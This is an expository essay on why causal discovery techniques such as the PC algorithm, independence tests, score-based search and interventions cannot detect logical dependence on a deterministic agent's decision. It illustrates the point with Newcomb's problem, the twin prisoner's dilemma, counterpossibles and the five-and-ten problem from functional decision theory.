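# Why causal discovery methods fail to find logical dependence on an agent's decision

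## What it means for other facts to depend on an agent's decision

Causal discovery is the practice of inferring, from observational or experimental data, which variables causally influence which others. The input is usually a table with a row for each case and a column for each variable, meaning anything that can take different values. A table on lung cancer might have a row for each person and columns for smoking, cancer and some gene. In experimental data, the researcher has set one of the variables from outside, which is called an intervention. The output is a causal graph, a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects and no chain of arrows leads back to where it began. An arrow from smoking to cancer means, roughly, that smoking affects cancer by some route that bypasses the other variables in the diagram. Often the data do not single out one graph. According to the Stanford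 Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Causal Models* (2018), correlations alone may fit several graphs equally well, and a procedure such as the PC algorithm, an established method, then returns the whole set.

Such a graph can help people choose between actions. Decision theorists often illustrate this with the smoking lesion problem, an imaginary world in which a lesion makes people fond of smoking and also gives them cancer, while smoking itself does no harm. A table of that world's population would show smokers getting cancer far more often than non-smokers. But the graph has arrows only from the lesion to smoking and from the lesion to cancer, so quitting would not improve a smoker's health. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, writes a version of this problem as a set of equations, one per variable, and attributes the variation in the table to differences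 between people. Each person corresponds to one setting of all the background factors, such as parental genes, that the equations leave unexplained.

Some decision theories need a further kind of arrow, one that represents logical dependence. To apply these theories, an agent needs to know which other facts depend on the output of its own decision program, including facts that its action cannot causally influence. Two facts can be logically dependent because they involve the same computation or related ones. Two well-known puzzles show why logical dependence is worth finding.

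### Newcomb's problem and the twin prisoner's dilemma

In Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969, an agent faces a clear box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take the opaque box alone ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). Earlier, a predictor with a good record forecast the choice and put the million in the opaque box if and only if she expected one-boxing. The contents of both boxes are now fixed. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, set the predictor's accuracy at 99%.

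An agent who follows causal decision theory rates each act by what it would cause. She finds no arrow from her act to the contents of the opaque box, so she treats the probability that it is full as a fixed value p. One-boxing is then worth p × $1,000,000, and two-boxing is worth exactly $1,000 more, whatever p is, so she takes both boxes. The predictor has usually foreseen this and left the opaque box empty, so she gets only $1,000.

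Under evidential decision theory, the main rival, an agent rates each act by how good it would be to learn that she had done it. One-boxing is strong evidence that the box is full, although it does not cause the box to be full. Its expected value is therefore 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000, against $11,000 for two-boxing, so she one-boxes. By the same reasoning, at least on the standard version of the theory, she gives up smoking in the lesion problem because smoking would be evidence that she has the lesion, even though giving it up does nothing to prevent the lesion.

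The twin prisoner's dilemma has the same structure. Two identical deterministic agents, each aware that the other is identical, sit in separate rooms and choose whether to cooperate or defect. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, use these payoffs:

| | Twin cooperates | Twin defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | 2 each | agent 0, twin 3 |
| **Agent defects** | agent 3, twin 0 | 1 each |

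A causal reasoner again assigns a fixed probability p to the other party's move, here the twin cooperating. Cooperating is worth 2p and defecting is worth 3p + (1 − p) = 2p + 1, so she defects. Her twin does the same, and each gets 1 when both could have had 2. Her calculation gave weight to the two outcomes in which only one of them defects, which identical deterministic agents cannot reach.

Many decision theorists accept these results. They think defection and two-boxing are rational, and that Newcomb's predictor happens to reward irrational people. Sjölander finds that decades of argument have produced no consensus.

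### Functional decision theory

Yudkowsky and Soares propose a third theory, functional decision theory. A causal decision theorist asks which physical act would lead to the best outcome, while a functional decision theorist asks which output of her decision procedure would. She counts the predictor's forecast and the twin's move among the things that depend on that output, although her physical act causes neither. The twin uses the same reasoning she does, and the predictor based the forecast on some representation of that reasoning, perhaps a mental model, notes or a computer simulation. If the reasoning had led to a different conclusion, the forecast and the twin's move would have been different too.

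Yudkowsky and Soares call this relation subjunctive dependence. The term includes causal dependence, but their theory is distinctive because it also covers dependence without causation. They illustrate this with two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe, both computing 6288 + 1048. Anyone who sees 7336 on one display can be fairly sure that the other shows it too. They argue that this agreement doesn't require a common cause, such as the shared history of calculators on Earth, because the displays would still match if the second calculator were on the far side of the universe, built by aliens who had discovered arithmetic for themselves.

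Two facts can match without one depending on the other. Suppose a calculator in Paris and another in Tokyo both happen to be pink. If the Parisian owner had bought a green one, the calculator in Tokyo would still be pink.

A forecast can depend on the agent's procedure even when the forecaster never imitates it. In *Cheating Death in Damascus* (2020), Levinstein and Soares describe a case in which Death finds people using an appointment book that lists their whereabouts in advance. If the book is reliable, they argue, its entry for a given day depends on the output of the agent's decision procedure. They also describe a version of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor looks only at eye colour. The agent has blue eyes, and 99 per cent of blue-eyed people take both boxes. Here, they say, the forecast does not depend on the agent's procedure, and a functional decision theorist should take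 both boxes.

These two verdicts are harder to combine than they look, because the eye-colour predictor may also have an excellent record. She differs from the appointment book in what each forecast would have been if the agent's procedure had given the opposite result, and a list of past successes does not contain that information.

### Runs, functions and logical facts

The theory rests on a distinction between a physical run of a program and the mathematical function that the program computes. A run is an event that happens on particular hardware at a particular time, and a cosmic ray can corrupt it. The function is an abstract pairing of inputs with outputs, and any number of runs on different machines can compute it. Soares and Fallenstein apply this distinction to what an agent should vary when she imagines acting differently. Causal decision theorists vary the physical output of the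 hardware, while on the newer view she should vary the logical output of the algorithm, which also changes the output of every other correct run of it.

The graphs for Newcomb's problem show the difference. In the causal graph, arrows run from the agent's predisposition to her act and to the prediction. A causal decision theorist sets the act, which removes the arrow from the predisposition to the act and leaves the contents of the box unchanged. In the graph for functional decision theory, the output of the decision function replaces the predisposition, and the agent sets that output instead. Setting it to "one-box" changes both the act and the prediction, and the box is filled as a result. The expected values are then $990,000 for one-boxing and $11,000 for two-boxing, the same as in evidential decision theory. Functional and evidential decision theory disagree in the lesion problem, where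 no arrow runs from the decision function to the lesion, so the functional decision theorist smokes.

The new variable is unusual because a deterministic program's text and input completely determine its output. That the program produces a particular output on a given input is therefore a logical fact, which definitions and proof alone settle, just as they settle that 6288 + 1048 = 7336. A person can have the source code and know all the rules of logic without having worked out the output. But if the program outputs 1 on that input, it does so in every possible world.

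When an agent asks what would happen "if this program had output 0", and the program in fact outputs 1, she is using a counterpossible, a conditional whose "if" part could not have been true. Ordinary logical implication can't tell her which counterpossibles to accept, because anything follows from a contradiction. Soares and Fallenstein give the example of a program that always outputs Low, where the payoffs are 3 for High, 2 for Med and 1 for Low. A short proof shows that the program does not output Med. In standard logic, it follows that if the program outputs Med, the payoff is 3, or any other number. A procedure that searches for proofs of such conditionals and acts on the first one with an attractive payoff can therefore recommend Med as the best choice.

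Yudkowsky and Soares considered and rejected a way to avoid counterpossibles, in which the agent asks what would happen if she used a different decision procedure. Using a different procedure is perfectly possible, but the predictor forecasts the one she really has. To make the forecast match the imagined act, she must suppose that everyone who predicts her real procedure predicts it as though it behaved like the substitute, which again means supposing a false output. Yudkowsky and Soares regard the difficulty as technical, and they point out that mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false. The comparison is fair for statements that nobody has settled, but it is less reassuring for an agent who has already worked out what her program outputs.

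### Five programs with the same output

A small example gives the problem a definite form. Let x be a full description of one decision problem. Let 1 stand for cooperating or one-boxing and 0 for the alternative. Five deterministic programs each receive x:

| Program | How it reaches its output | Output on x | Depends on A's output? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | the agent's decision program | 1 | |
| B | an exact copy of A on another machine | 1 | yes |
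| P | analyses A's source code and outputs the move it predicts | 1 | yes |
| E | never reads A, but responds to the same feature of x | 1 | no |
| C | has nothing to do with A | 1 | no |

B corresponds to the twin, P to the predictor, and E to the eye-colour predictor. Suppose x mentions a large sum of money, A's reasoning depends on the size of that sum, and E outputs 1 whenever it finds a sum that large. E will then agree with A on many problems because both respond to the size of the sum. But on the functional decision theorist's view, imagining that A outputs 0 on x changes neither the sum in x nor E's output. C could be a program that counts the characters in x and outputs 1 if the number is even, in which case it agrees with A only by luck, like the two pink calculators.

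The discovery task is to use the available evidence about these programs to distinguish the outputs that depend on A's output (those of B and P) from the outputs that merely match it (those of E and C). The evidence might include the programs' source code, their outputs on x or on other inputs, or the results of experiments. The outputs on x alone don't help, because all five programs output 1.

Some philosophers doubt that there is a right answer. If there is one, an agent who gets it wrong can end up with less. An agent who takes B for a mere match will defect against her twin and get 1 instead of 2. The opposite mistake is to treat an E-like predictor as though it were P. A blue-eyed agent who makes this mistake will take only the opaque box, which the predictor has already left empty because of her eye colour, and get nothing instead of $1,000.

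### Where the graph comes from

Functional decision theory does not include a method for finding which facts depend on an agent's decision. Yudkowsky and Soares would like an operation that takes any logical sentence and returns the probabilities that would hold if the sentence were true. It could give, for example, the probability of the Riemann hypothesis if the twin prime conjecture were false. They do not know how to define such an operation, so they give the agent a finished graph that already shows how changing one logical variable affects everything else.

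Causal decision theorists take their graph as given too, but they can appeal to the computer scientist Judea Pearl's account of how to infer causal structure from observation and experiment. No such account exists for the non-causal kinds of subjunctive dependence. Yudkowsky and Soares call finding one "perhaps the largest open problem" in the study of their theory, and they leave open whether Pearl's framework can accommodate these kinds of dependence.

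Soares and Fallenstein had already described why the graph is hard to build. A detailed model of the world consists of molecules, with no region labelled as an instance of A. The agent would have to recognise her own algorithm even in an opponent who uses another programming language or has deliberately scrambled the code. Finding every perfect copy would still not be enough. If an opponent does what the agent does 80% of the time and the opposite otherwise, the right graph gives that opponent's move two parents, A's output and a source of randomness, and no search for duplicates would produce that graph. The graph would also have to account for programs that correlate with A without referring to it, and for agents who act on a rough model of A. *Cheating Death in Damascus* adds that the theory needs some measure of similarity between algorithms, since the decision of a decent approximation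 of the agent should depend to some degree on hers. Levinstein and Soares concede that no full theory of such similarity exists, nor one of counterpossibles about logic.

Formal work can proceed without a solution by writing the dependence into the problem. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024) defines a decision problem to include a dependence function, which maps the agent's policy (the probability that she takes each action) to the policies of other parts of her environment. If the function returns the agent's own policy unchanged for some part of the environment, that part is in effect her copy. This is enough for comparing decision theories on stated problems, but it does not help an agent who meets B, P, E and C without labels.

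A forum post, *Operationalizing FDT*, offers a recipe for constructing the graph. One starts with an intuitive guess about which logical facts are upstream of which, then checks whether the agent's own probabilities for those facts are independent wherever the graph implies they should be, and revises the graph until they are. Its author grants that a proper formalization would not need the guess. The checking step is taken from causal discovery, which relies heavily on tests of independence.

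## Independence tests and a value that never varies

Two variables are independent when learning the value of one does not change the probabilities of the other. X and Y are conditionally independent given Z when learning X does not change the probabilities of Y for someone who already knows Z. In the best-known form of causal discovery, an analyst tests a table of data for both kinds of independence and then looks for a causal graph that would produce the independences found.

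### From independences to arrows

Two assumptions connect the graph to the table. The first is the causal Markov condition, which holds that each variable is independent of its non-effects, given its direct causes. Suppose football matches (M) cause traffic jams (J), jams make an employee late for work (L), and matches affect her in no other way. Someone who knows whether there was a jam this morning learns nothing more about her lateness by hearing that there was a match. So the graph M → J → L implies that M and L are independent given J.

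The second assumption, faithfulness, is the converse, that the data contain only the independences the graph implies. It can fail when two effects cancel. *A Mathematical Introduction to Causality* (Forré and Mooij, 2025) gives an example in which raising X by one unit raises Y by one unit, which in turn raises Z by one unit, while X also lowers Z directly by one unit. X and Z then look independent, although X influences Z by two routes. The effects must cancel exactly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a proof that, in linear models, the coefficients that produce such cancellation have measure zero, which means roughly that coefficients picked at random would almost never produce it. The encyclopedia treats faithfulness as a rule of method, since nothing in the nature of causation rules out such a coincidence.

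Even with both assumptions, several graphs may fit the same table. The graphs M → J → L, M ← J ← L and M ← J → L all imply that M and L are independent given J, and imply no other independence. Such graphs are Markov equivalent, and no independence test can distinguish them. A collider, a variable that two arrows point to, produces a different pattern. If no arrow joins its two causes, they are independent on their own but dependent given the collider. *From Statistical to Causal Learning* (Schölkopf and von Kügelgen, 2022) gives the general rule that two graphs are Markov equivalent exactly when they connect the same pairs of variables and contain the same colliders whose causes are not joined by an arrow.

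The PC algorithm uses these patterns to build a graph. Let R stand for roadworks. Suppose that matches and roadworks each occur on half of all days, independently of each other, and that the chance of a jam is 10% with neither, 70% with one and 90% with both. An analyst who knows none of this, but has a large table of days, proceeds as follows:

1. She connects every pair of variables, which gives the edges M–R, M–J and R–J.
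2. She tests each pair on its own. M and R are independent, so she deletes M–R. Jams occur on 80% of match days and 40% of other days, so M–J stays. R–J stays for the same reason.
3. She tests the remaining pairs again, given a neighbouring variable. On days with roadworks, the chance of a jam is 90% with a match and 70% without, so M–J survives. R–J survives too.
4. She adds directions. M and R both connect to J but not to each other, and she found them independent without conditioning on J. J must therefore be a collider, and the graph is M → J ← R.

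The last step works because a chain or a fork through J would have made M and R dependent in step 2. The table also shows the dependence that a collider creates. Among days with a jam, 88% of those without roadworks had a match, but only 56% of those with roadworks did, because roadworks already partly explain the jam.

When there are more variables, she repeats step 3 with larger and larger sets of neighbours. The PC algorithm assumes that the table includes every common cause of any two of its variables. Schölkopf and von Kügelgen describe FCI, a related algorithm that doesn't make this assumption.

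### The same steps on the five programs

Now suppose the table has a column for each of the programs A, B, P, E and C, and a row for each time someone runs all five on the input x. Every cell contains a 1. PC starts with ten edges, one for each pair of programs, and first tests whether A and B are independent.

Information theory gives the result of an ideal test, one that has access to the true probabilities. The entropy of a variable measures how uncertain its value is:

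H(A) = −Σ p(a) log p(a),

where the sum runs over the possible values a. A outputs 1 with probability 1, so H(A) = −1 × log 1 = 0. Mutual information measures how much of that uncertainty disappears when one learns another variable:

I(A; B) = H(A) − H(A | B).

The mutual information I(A; B) = H(A) − H(A | B) is never negative, and it is zero exactly when A and B are independent. Since H(A | B) is not negative either, I(A; B) cannot exceed H(A), which is zero because A never varies. So I(A; B) is zero, and A and B are independent. Conditioning on other programs Z makes no difference, because I(A; B | Z) cannot exceed H(A | Z), which cannot exceed H(A).

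The same argument applies to each of the ten pairs, so an ideal test finds them all independent. PC therefore deletes all ten edges in the first round and returns the empty graph, which has five points and no arrows.

This may look strange, since A and B agree in every row. But an independence test does not measure agreement. It measures how far learning one output changes the probabilities of the other, and someone who already gives "B outputs 1" a probability of 1 has nothing left to learn from A. The difference is easier to see if we imagine that A's output varied from row to row and B always copied it:

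| Share of rows in which A outputs 1 | Rows in which B matches A | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | all | 1 bit |
| 90% | all | 0.47 bits |
| 99% | all | 0.08 bits |
| 100% | all | 0 |

The empty graph correctly omits any dependence of E and C on A's output, but it also wrongly omits the dependence of B and P. A functional decision theorist who relied on it would treat her twin's move and the contents of the opaque box as fixed, so she would defect and take both boxes, as a causal decision theorist does.

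The procedure would not alert her to the mistake. When all the probability lies on a single row, every graph satisfies the Markov condition, because every independence a graph could require holds. Only the empty graph is also faithful, because only it implies all of those independences. PC's answer, the empty graph, therefore meets both conditions the method relies on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that analysts can often detect a failure of faithfulness, because sometimes no graph is faithful to the data. That sign is missing here because the empty graph is faithful, even though it is wrong.

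A's output on x could not have varied under any circumstances, so a graph with arrows from A to B and P is certain to violate faithfulness. The usual defence of faithfulness is that effects cancel only by a coincidence that a slightly different system would not show. That defence doesn't help here, because this violation involves no coincidence.

A theorem of Pearl's, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also sets out, gives conditions under which the probabilities determine a unique graph. The variables must have a known order in time and no hidden common causes, and the true graph must satisfy the Markov condition. Every possible combination of values must have a positive probability. The true graph must also be minimal, which means that deleting any of its arrows would break the Markov condition. Since A always outputs 1, the requirement of positive probabilities fails if 0 counts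 as a possible output. If the analyst instead lists 1 as the only possible output, minimality fails, because she can delete the arrow from A to B and the Markov condition still holds. An agent who has not yet worked out A's output may well give 0 a positive probability, but that probability describes her own uncertainty and does not appear in a table of runs.

The Markov condition can fail when two variables record some of the same information. For instance, if X, Y and Z are independent, X + Y and Y + Z are still dependent because both contain Y, although neither causes the other. The columns for A and B contain the same information, since both record the value of one function at x. If that value changed from row to row, the analyst would see a perfect correlation between two machines with no causal link, and she would have to explain it. Because the value is constant, she sees no correlation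 to explain.

### What real tests return

In practice, an independence test uses a finite table of data. The most familiar measure, the correlation coefficient, divides the covariance of two variables by the product of their standard deviations. A and B never vary in the table, so their covariance and standard deviations are all zero and the coefficient is 0/0. Depending on the software, the analyst may get an error, a missing value or a default value. From an error she could at least learn that a column is constant, but not whether B's output depends on A's.

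For variables with a few distinct values, analysts more often use a chi-squared test or its close relative, the G test. Forré and Mooij define the statistic as

G = 2 Σ N(a,b) log [N(a,b) × N / (N(a) × N(b))],

where N is the number of rows, N(a,b) counts the rows with a particular pair of values, and N(a) and N(b) count the rows with each value separately. G equals 2N times the mutual information estimated from the table. If the variables are independent, G approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with (r − 1)(c − 1) degrees of freedom, where r and c are the numbers of values that the two variables can take. The derivation assumes that each variable has at least two values and that every combination has a positive probability.

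A and B each take only one value, so their table has a single cell, containing N. The logarithm in G is log 1, so G is 0, and there are (1 − 1)(1 − 1) = 0 degrees of freedom. If an analyst adds an empty row and column for the output 0, there is one degree of freedom, but G is still 0 and the p-value is 1, so PC deletes the edge.

Normally, a test can detect even a weak dependence if the table has enough rows, because G/N approaches twice the true mutual information as the table grows. Forré and Mooij warn that nobody can know in advance how many rows this will take, because the mutual information may be arbitrarily close to zero. For A and B, the mutual information is exactly zero, so no number of rows is enough. Running the programs 10,000 times adds 10,000 identical rows, and G stays at 0.

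A single exception would change the result. Suppose that A and B both output 1 in 99 rows of a 100-row table and both output 0 in the other. G is then 11.2, far above 3.84, the usual 5% threshold for one degree of freedom. That threshold is only approximate with so few exceptions, but an exact calculation also gives a low p-value, 0.01. Two deterministic programs that run correctly will never produce such a row as long as the input is x.

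### Scores, noise and changes of environment

Some causal discovery methods avoid independence tests. In a score-based search, the analyst gives every candidate graph a score and picks the highest. One common choice, the Bayesian information criterion, is

score = log p(data | graph, best parameters) − (k/2) log m,

where m is the number of rows and k is the number of parameters in the graph. The first term rewards fit, and the second penalises complexity. Schölkopf and von Kügelgen give the number of possible graphs on five variables as 29,281. With the right parameters, every one of them assigns probability 1 to a table full of 1s, so the first term is 0 for all of them and only the penalty separates them.

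If each program's output can be 0 or 1, the empty graph has five parameters, one probability per program. Adding an arrow from A to B makes six, because B then needs one probability for each output of A. The extra parameter lowers the score by 2.3 with 100 rows and by 4.6 with 10,000, so adding rows increases the empty graph's lead. If the analyst instead allows each program only the value it takes, no graph has any parameters and all 29,281 graphs have the same score.

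A Bayesian score averages the fit over a prior distribution for the parameters. With a uniform prior on each probability, the graph with an arrow from A to B gets exactly the same score as the graph without it. Other priors can give the two graphs different scores, but the difference then comes from the prior, since both graphs fit the data equally well.

Other methods use the shape of the noise. In an additive noise model, the effect is a function of the cause plus an independent random term, Y = f(X) + V. The analyst fits a curve that predicts Y from X, checks whether the remaining errors are independent of X, then repeats both steps with the variables swapped. As Schölkopf and von Kügelgen explain, usually only the causal direction passes, although the method fails in some cases, such as a straight-line relation with normally distributed noise. When the method works, it can reveal the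 direction of an arrow between just two variables, which independence tests cannot do.

With A and B, every data point lies at (1, 1). Any curve through that point fits perfectly and leaves errors of zero, so both causal directions pass the independence test. A and C give the same result. A related method assumes no noise and compares the distribution of the cause with the slope of the function, but it also needs a cause that varies. Outputs of 0 and 1 are simple to model, but this doesn't solve the problem. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the probabilities of discrete variables identify only the set of Markov equivalent graphs unless one makes assumptions about the form of the functions.

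A third family of methods looks for relations that stay the same when circumstances change. Schölkopf and von Kügelgen give the example of weather stations in Austria and Switzerland. The distribution of the stations' altitudes differs between the two countries, but temperature should depend on altitude in much the same way in both, because the physics is the same. The reverse relation, from temperature to altitude, would differ. The stability of the first relation is therefore evidence that altitude affects temperature.

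For the programs, a change of environment might mean running them in another country, in another year or on another make of computer. In every environment, B and C both output 1 whenever A does, although C only counts characters. C's accidental match with A is therefore as stable as B's real dependence on A. Since A never outputs 0 in any environment, we can't observe what B or C would do if it did.

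Mooij, Magliacane and Claassen (2020), in *Joint Causal Inference from Multiple Contexts*, get the same kind of evidence another way, by pooling the data from all environments into one table and adding columns that describe the environment. In their example, a researcher wants to know whether violent computer games make pupils aggressive. One added column records whether the government had banned the most violent games, and another whether the school had taken measures against aggression. She can then apply an ordinary discovery method such as PC to the enlarged table, with the background knowledge that the pupils' behaviour did not cause the ban or the measures.

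For the five programs, the added columns would vary, but the original columns would stay constant and so would be independent of the added ones too. The outputs would vary if the environments supplied different inputs, but the table would then describe what the programs do across many problems, whereas the agent's question is about x.

### Hardware errors

Hardware errors can corrupt individual runs, so in a long enough series A will sometimes output 0 on x. These errors might seem to supply the missing variation and so allow PC to find the arrows.

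The errors make the columns vary, but they affect the programs' runs, not the functions the programs compute. Suppose A and its copy B run on separate machines and each gives the wrong output once in 1,000 runs. In 10,000 rows, A and B will each output 0 about ten times, but almost never in the same row, since a double error should occur only once in a million rows. If the ten errors of each program fall in different rows, G is about 0.02, well below the threshold of 3.84. The test now has a full degree of freedom and its assumptions hold, but it still finds no dependence between A and B.

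In the graph for functional decision theory, the function is a common parent of both runs. But a common cause makes its effects correlate only if it varies. If everyone in the smoking lesion problem had the lesion, smokers would get cancer no more often than non-smokers. The function's value at x is likewise constant, and only the noise varies, affecting each machine separately.

Errors can also coincide, which makes the table misleading. Suppose that A shares a computer with C, that B runs in another building, and that a faulty power supply occasionally corrupts every output of the shared computer. A and C will then fail together, and PC will connect them while leaving B unconnected. This is a correct finding about the power supply, but an agent who took it for logical dependence would pick C instead of B. These errors don't help PC find P either. P analyses A's source code, which a bit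 flipped during one of A's runs leaves unchanged, so the forecast remains 1.

An error in the stored source code would have a different effect. If it occurred before anyone copied or analysed the code, A, B and P might all output 0 while E and C still output 1. The table would then show the right grouping. But the dependence would be ordinary causation from a shared file to three machines, so the method would miss a twin whose builders had arrived at the same algorithm independently. The damaged file would also contain a different program, so the new rows would show what that program outputs on x. The original program's output on x would still be 1.

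## Interventions and why a program's output cannot be set

When a variable never changes by itself, an experimenter can sometimes change it. If a bakery always runs its oven at 200 degrees, its records can't show how temperature affects the bread, but the baker can turn the dial to 180 and look at the loaves. In causal discovery, this is an intervention, and data from interventions can reveal arrows that independence tests on ordinary data would miss. The next question is whether someone could intervene on A's output in the same way.

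### Replacing one equation

A structural causal model has one equation for each variable:

X = f(parents of X, noise).

The parents of X are the variables with arrows into it, and the noise stands for everything the model leaves out. Galhotra and Halpern (2024), in *Intervention and Conditioning in Causal Bayesian Networks*, define an intervention as a change to the model. Setting X to x means replacing the equation for X with X = x and keeping all the other equations.

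In the traffic example, jams (J) have matches (M) and roadworks (R) as parents. Suppose the police force a jam by closing a lane. The equation J = f(M, R, noise) becomes J = 1. The equations for the employee's lateness (L) and for matches stay the same, so she is late more often, but a match is no more likely. Merely seeing a jam, however, is evidence of a match. With the probabilities given earlier, matches take place on 50% of all days but on 67% of days with a jam. Someone who sees a jam should therefore raise her probability of a match to 67%, while someone who has created the jam should leave it at 50%.

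An experimenter can use this difference to choose between Markov equivalent graphs. M → J → L and M ← J ← L imply the same independences, but if she forces jams and only the employee's lateness changes, she can rule out the second graph.

Interventions can also show which of two deterministic variables controls the other. Suppose a lamp is on exactly when a switch is up. A table of switch positions and lamp states doesn't show which controls which. But if someone flips the switch at random, the lamp changes with it, and if someone unscrews the bulb, the switch stays where it is.

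In *Efficient Neural Causal Discovery without Acyclicity Constraints*, Lippe, Cohen and Gavves (2021) tested this on a much larger scale with an algorithm called ENCO. For each variable, ENCO trains a neural network on ordinary data to predict that variable from the others. It then checks which candidate arrows still improve the predictions on data in which someone has set one variable at random. Arrows that match the real mechanisms still help, because an intervention replaces only one mechanism, while reversed arrows make the predictions worse. A small penalty on every arrow removes those that don't improve the predictions.

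One of the test networks, about diabetes, has 413 variables, many of them deterministic. On average, ENCO's graph differed from the true one by two arrows, while SDI, a rival algorithm, made about 422 errors. ENCO had data from interventions on every variable, which few real studies could supply. Still, the result shows that determinism alone does not prevent an algorithm from recovering causal structure. ENCO also does not strictly require faithfulness, the assumption that a constant output always violates.

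### Four requirements

The oven, the jam and the lamp all meet four requirements that experimenters rarely need to spell out:

- The variable could have had the other value.
- Someone can replace the variable's mechanism without altering the other mechanisms. This is called modularity.
- Whatever sets the variable has no other link to the outcome.
- The altered system still has a definite state.

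"A outputs 0 on x" has trouble with each of them.

Galhotra and Halpern's models list the possible values of each variable, and an intervention picks one from the list. Program A outputs 1 on input x in every possible world, so its list should contain only 1. A modeller can still add 0 to the list and replace the equation A = 1 with A = 0, since the algebra works the same way for any constant. B then becomes 0 if her model includes the equation B = A, but stays at 1 if it includes B = 1 instead, so the calculation only returns the dependence she wrote into the model. She could check a model of an oven against the loaves it bakes, but she can't check this result the same way, because there is no system in which A outputs 0 on x.

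**Modularity.** Judea Pearl, as quoted by Galhotra and Halpern, requires of the relationships in a causal model that "it is conceivable to change one such relationship without changing the others". Galhotra and Halpern formalize this by treating the equations as probabilistically independent, so learning how one variable responds to its parents gives no information about how another responds to its own. The equations for A and B are fully dependent, because learning what A computes also tells you what B computes.

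Functional decision theorists deal with this by giving the shared function a variable of its own and setting that. But the function's value follows from facts that other programs also use. Suppose the sum of money in x is $1,000,000 and A outputs 1 because this is more than $1,000. One way for the function to give 0 instead is for that comparison to be false. E makes the same comparison, so it would also output 0, and it would look as though E depended on A.

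An intervention must have no link to the outcome except through the variable it sets. Suppose the police close the lane only when it snows. If the employee is late on those days, the snow may be the reason. With A, it is hard to find anything that could set the output, since no event can change the value of a fixed function at x. Some events can change what a machine does on a particular occasion, but they may also affect the outcome in other ways.

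Yudkowsky and Soares give an example in which an agent may take either $1 or $100. Very rarely, a cosmic ray makes her do the opposite of what she would otherwise do, and she then needs a $1,000 hospital check-up. If she nearly always takes the $1, then whenever she takes the $100, a ray has struck her and she loses $900 overall. An evidential decision theorist who knows this takes the $1. Her belief about what happens when she takes the $100 is accurate, but she can't use it to judge what the $100 would be worth to her, because the ray causes both the choice and the hospital bill.

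In a causal model without cycles, the equations have exactly one solution for each setting of the background factors. This remains true after an intervention, so on a day when the police force a jam, the employee is either late or not. But if someone adds "A outputs 0" to the facts about A's code, the combined statements have no solution.

### What follows from a false output

In classical logic, a contradiction makes every statement provable, a result known as the principle of explosion. Suppose an agent has worked out from A's code that A outputs 1 on x. She now adds the premise that A outputs 0, and reasons as follows:

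1. A outputs 1. She has already proved this.
2. Either A outputs 1 or C outputs 0. An "either-or" statement is true if one of its halves is true.
3. A does not output 1. This follows from the new premise.
4. C outputs 0. Step 3 rules out the other half of step 2.

This conclusion is absurd, because C only counts characters. By the same reasoning, she could prove that C outputs 1, that the opaque box is full, and that it is empty. She can also reach an absurd conclusion more quickly with arithmetic. If A's only output is both 1 and 0, then 1 = 0. Multiplying both sides by 1,000,000 gives 1,000,000 = 0, so a full box is worth the same as an empty one.

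Removing step 1 doesn't solve the problem, because she could derive it again from the code. She has to give up at least one of the facts from which she derived it. The other programs' outputs then depend on which one she chooses:

| What she gives up | B | P | E | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's machine ran without error | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A's machine holds its actual code | 1 | 0 if P reads the new code, otherwise 1 | 1 | 1 |
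| $1,000,000 is more than $1,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| A's function gives 1 when the sum is more than $1,000 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

A functional decision theorist wants the bottom row, in which B and P change while E and C do not, but classical logic gives her no reason to prefer it. A machine error or a change of code could happen, whereas the bottom row requires a function to differ from its own definition. She then faces the same problem with the definition of A's function. It implies that the function gives 1 for large sums, so she has to give up part of the definition too and decide what else that affects.

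Soares and Fallenstein ask which laws of logic an algorithm would break by producing a different output from the one it actually produces, and how breaking them would affect other logical statements. They do not know the answers and are not sure the questions are meaningful.

### The five-and-ten problem

An agent that reasons by classical logic can be misled even when the choice is trivial. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, describe an agent that can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill and cares only about money. It knows its own source code and that of its environment, which pays out whatever the agent takes.

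The agent searches for proofs of statements of the form "if I take $5, I get x, and if I take $10, I get y", where x and y can be 0, 5 or 10. If it finds a proof in which x is greater than y, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10. Given enough time to search, the agent always takes the $5, even though taking $10 pays more.

The explanation uses Löb's theorem, a result about formal theories that can reason about their own proofs. By the theorem, if such a theory proves "if P is provable, then P is true", it also proves P. Let P be the statement "if the agent takes $5, it gets $5, and if it takes $10, it gets nothing".

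Suppose P is provable. The agent will then find a proof, see that 5 is greater than 0 and take the $5. The first half of P is true because the agent gets $5. The second half is also true because the agent does not take the $10, and in classical logic an "if-then" statement is true whenever its "if" part is false. So if P is provable, it is true. The agent's theory can reproduce this argument, so by Löb's theorem it proves P, and the agent finds the proof and takes the $5.

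Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof. Every step is valid, but the conclusion is useless for deciding whether to take the $10. More thinking does not correct the mistake. Experience does not correct it either, because the agent never takes the $10 and so never sees what it would get.

The agent's rule favours the $5 whenever it finds a suitable proof, but spurious proofs can also lead an agent without this bias to the wrong choice. Demski and Garrabrant consider an agent that looks for any proof about what its actions lead to, starting with the shortest, and takes the better action. It takes the $10 in this simple environment. But if someone rewrites the environment's code so that it behaves the same and is harder to analyse, the shortest proof is a spurious one that bypasses the complicated code.

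One remedy is to keep the agent from proving what it will do. Soares and Fallenstein explain that the proof-searching procedure, which can recommend Med to a program that always outputs Low, does not make this mistake about itself. It looks for proofs of the best outcomes first. If it could prove that it would not choose some policy, it could also prove, by explosion, that this policy leads to the best outcome. It would then choose that policy, which contradicts the first proof. So if the underlying theory is consistent, no such proof exists, and the procedure picks the best policy for which it can prove an outcome.

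This approach is useful for finding logical dependence because no one has to label the copies in advance. A proof of "if A outputs 0, then B outputs 0" can use the fact that the two programs share their code. But the safeguard applies only when the procedure is analysing itself. An agent who has already proved that A outputs 1 can also prove "if A outputs 0, then B outputs 1", and classical logic provides no way to tell which statement describes the real dependence.

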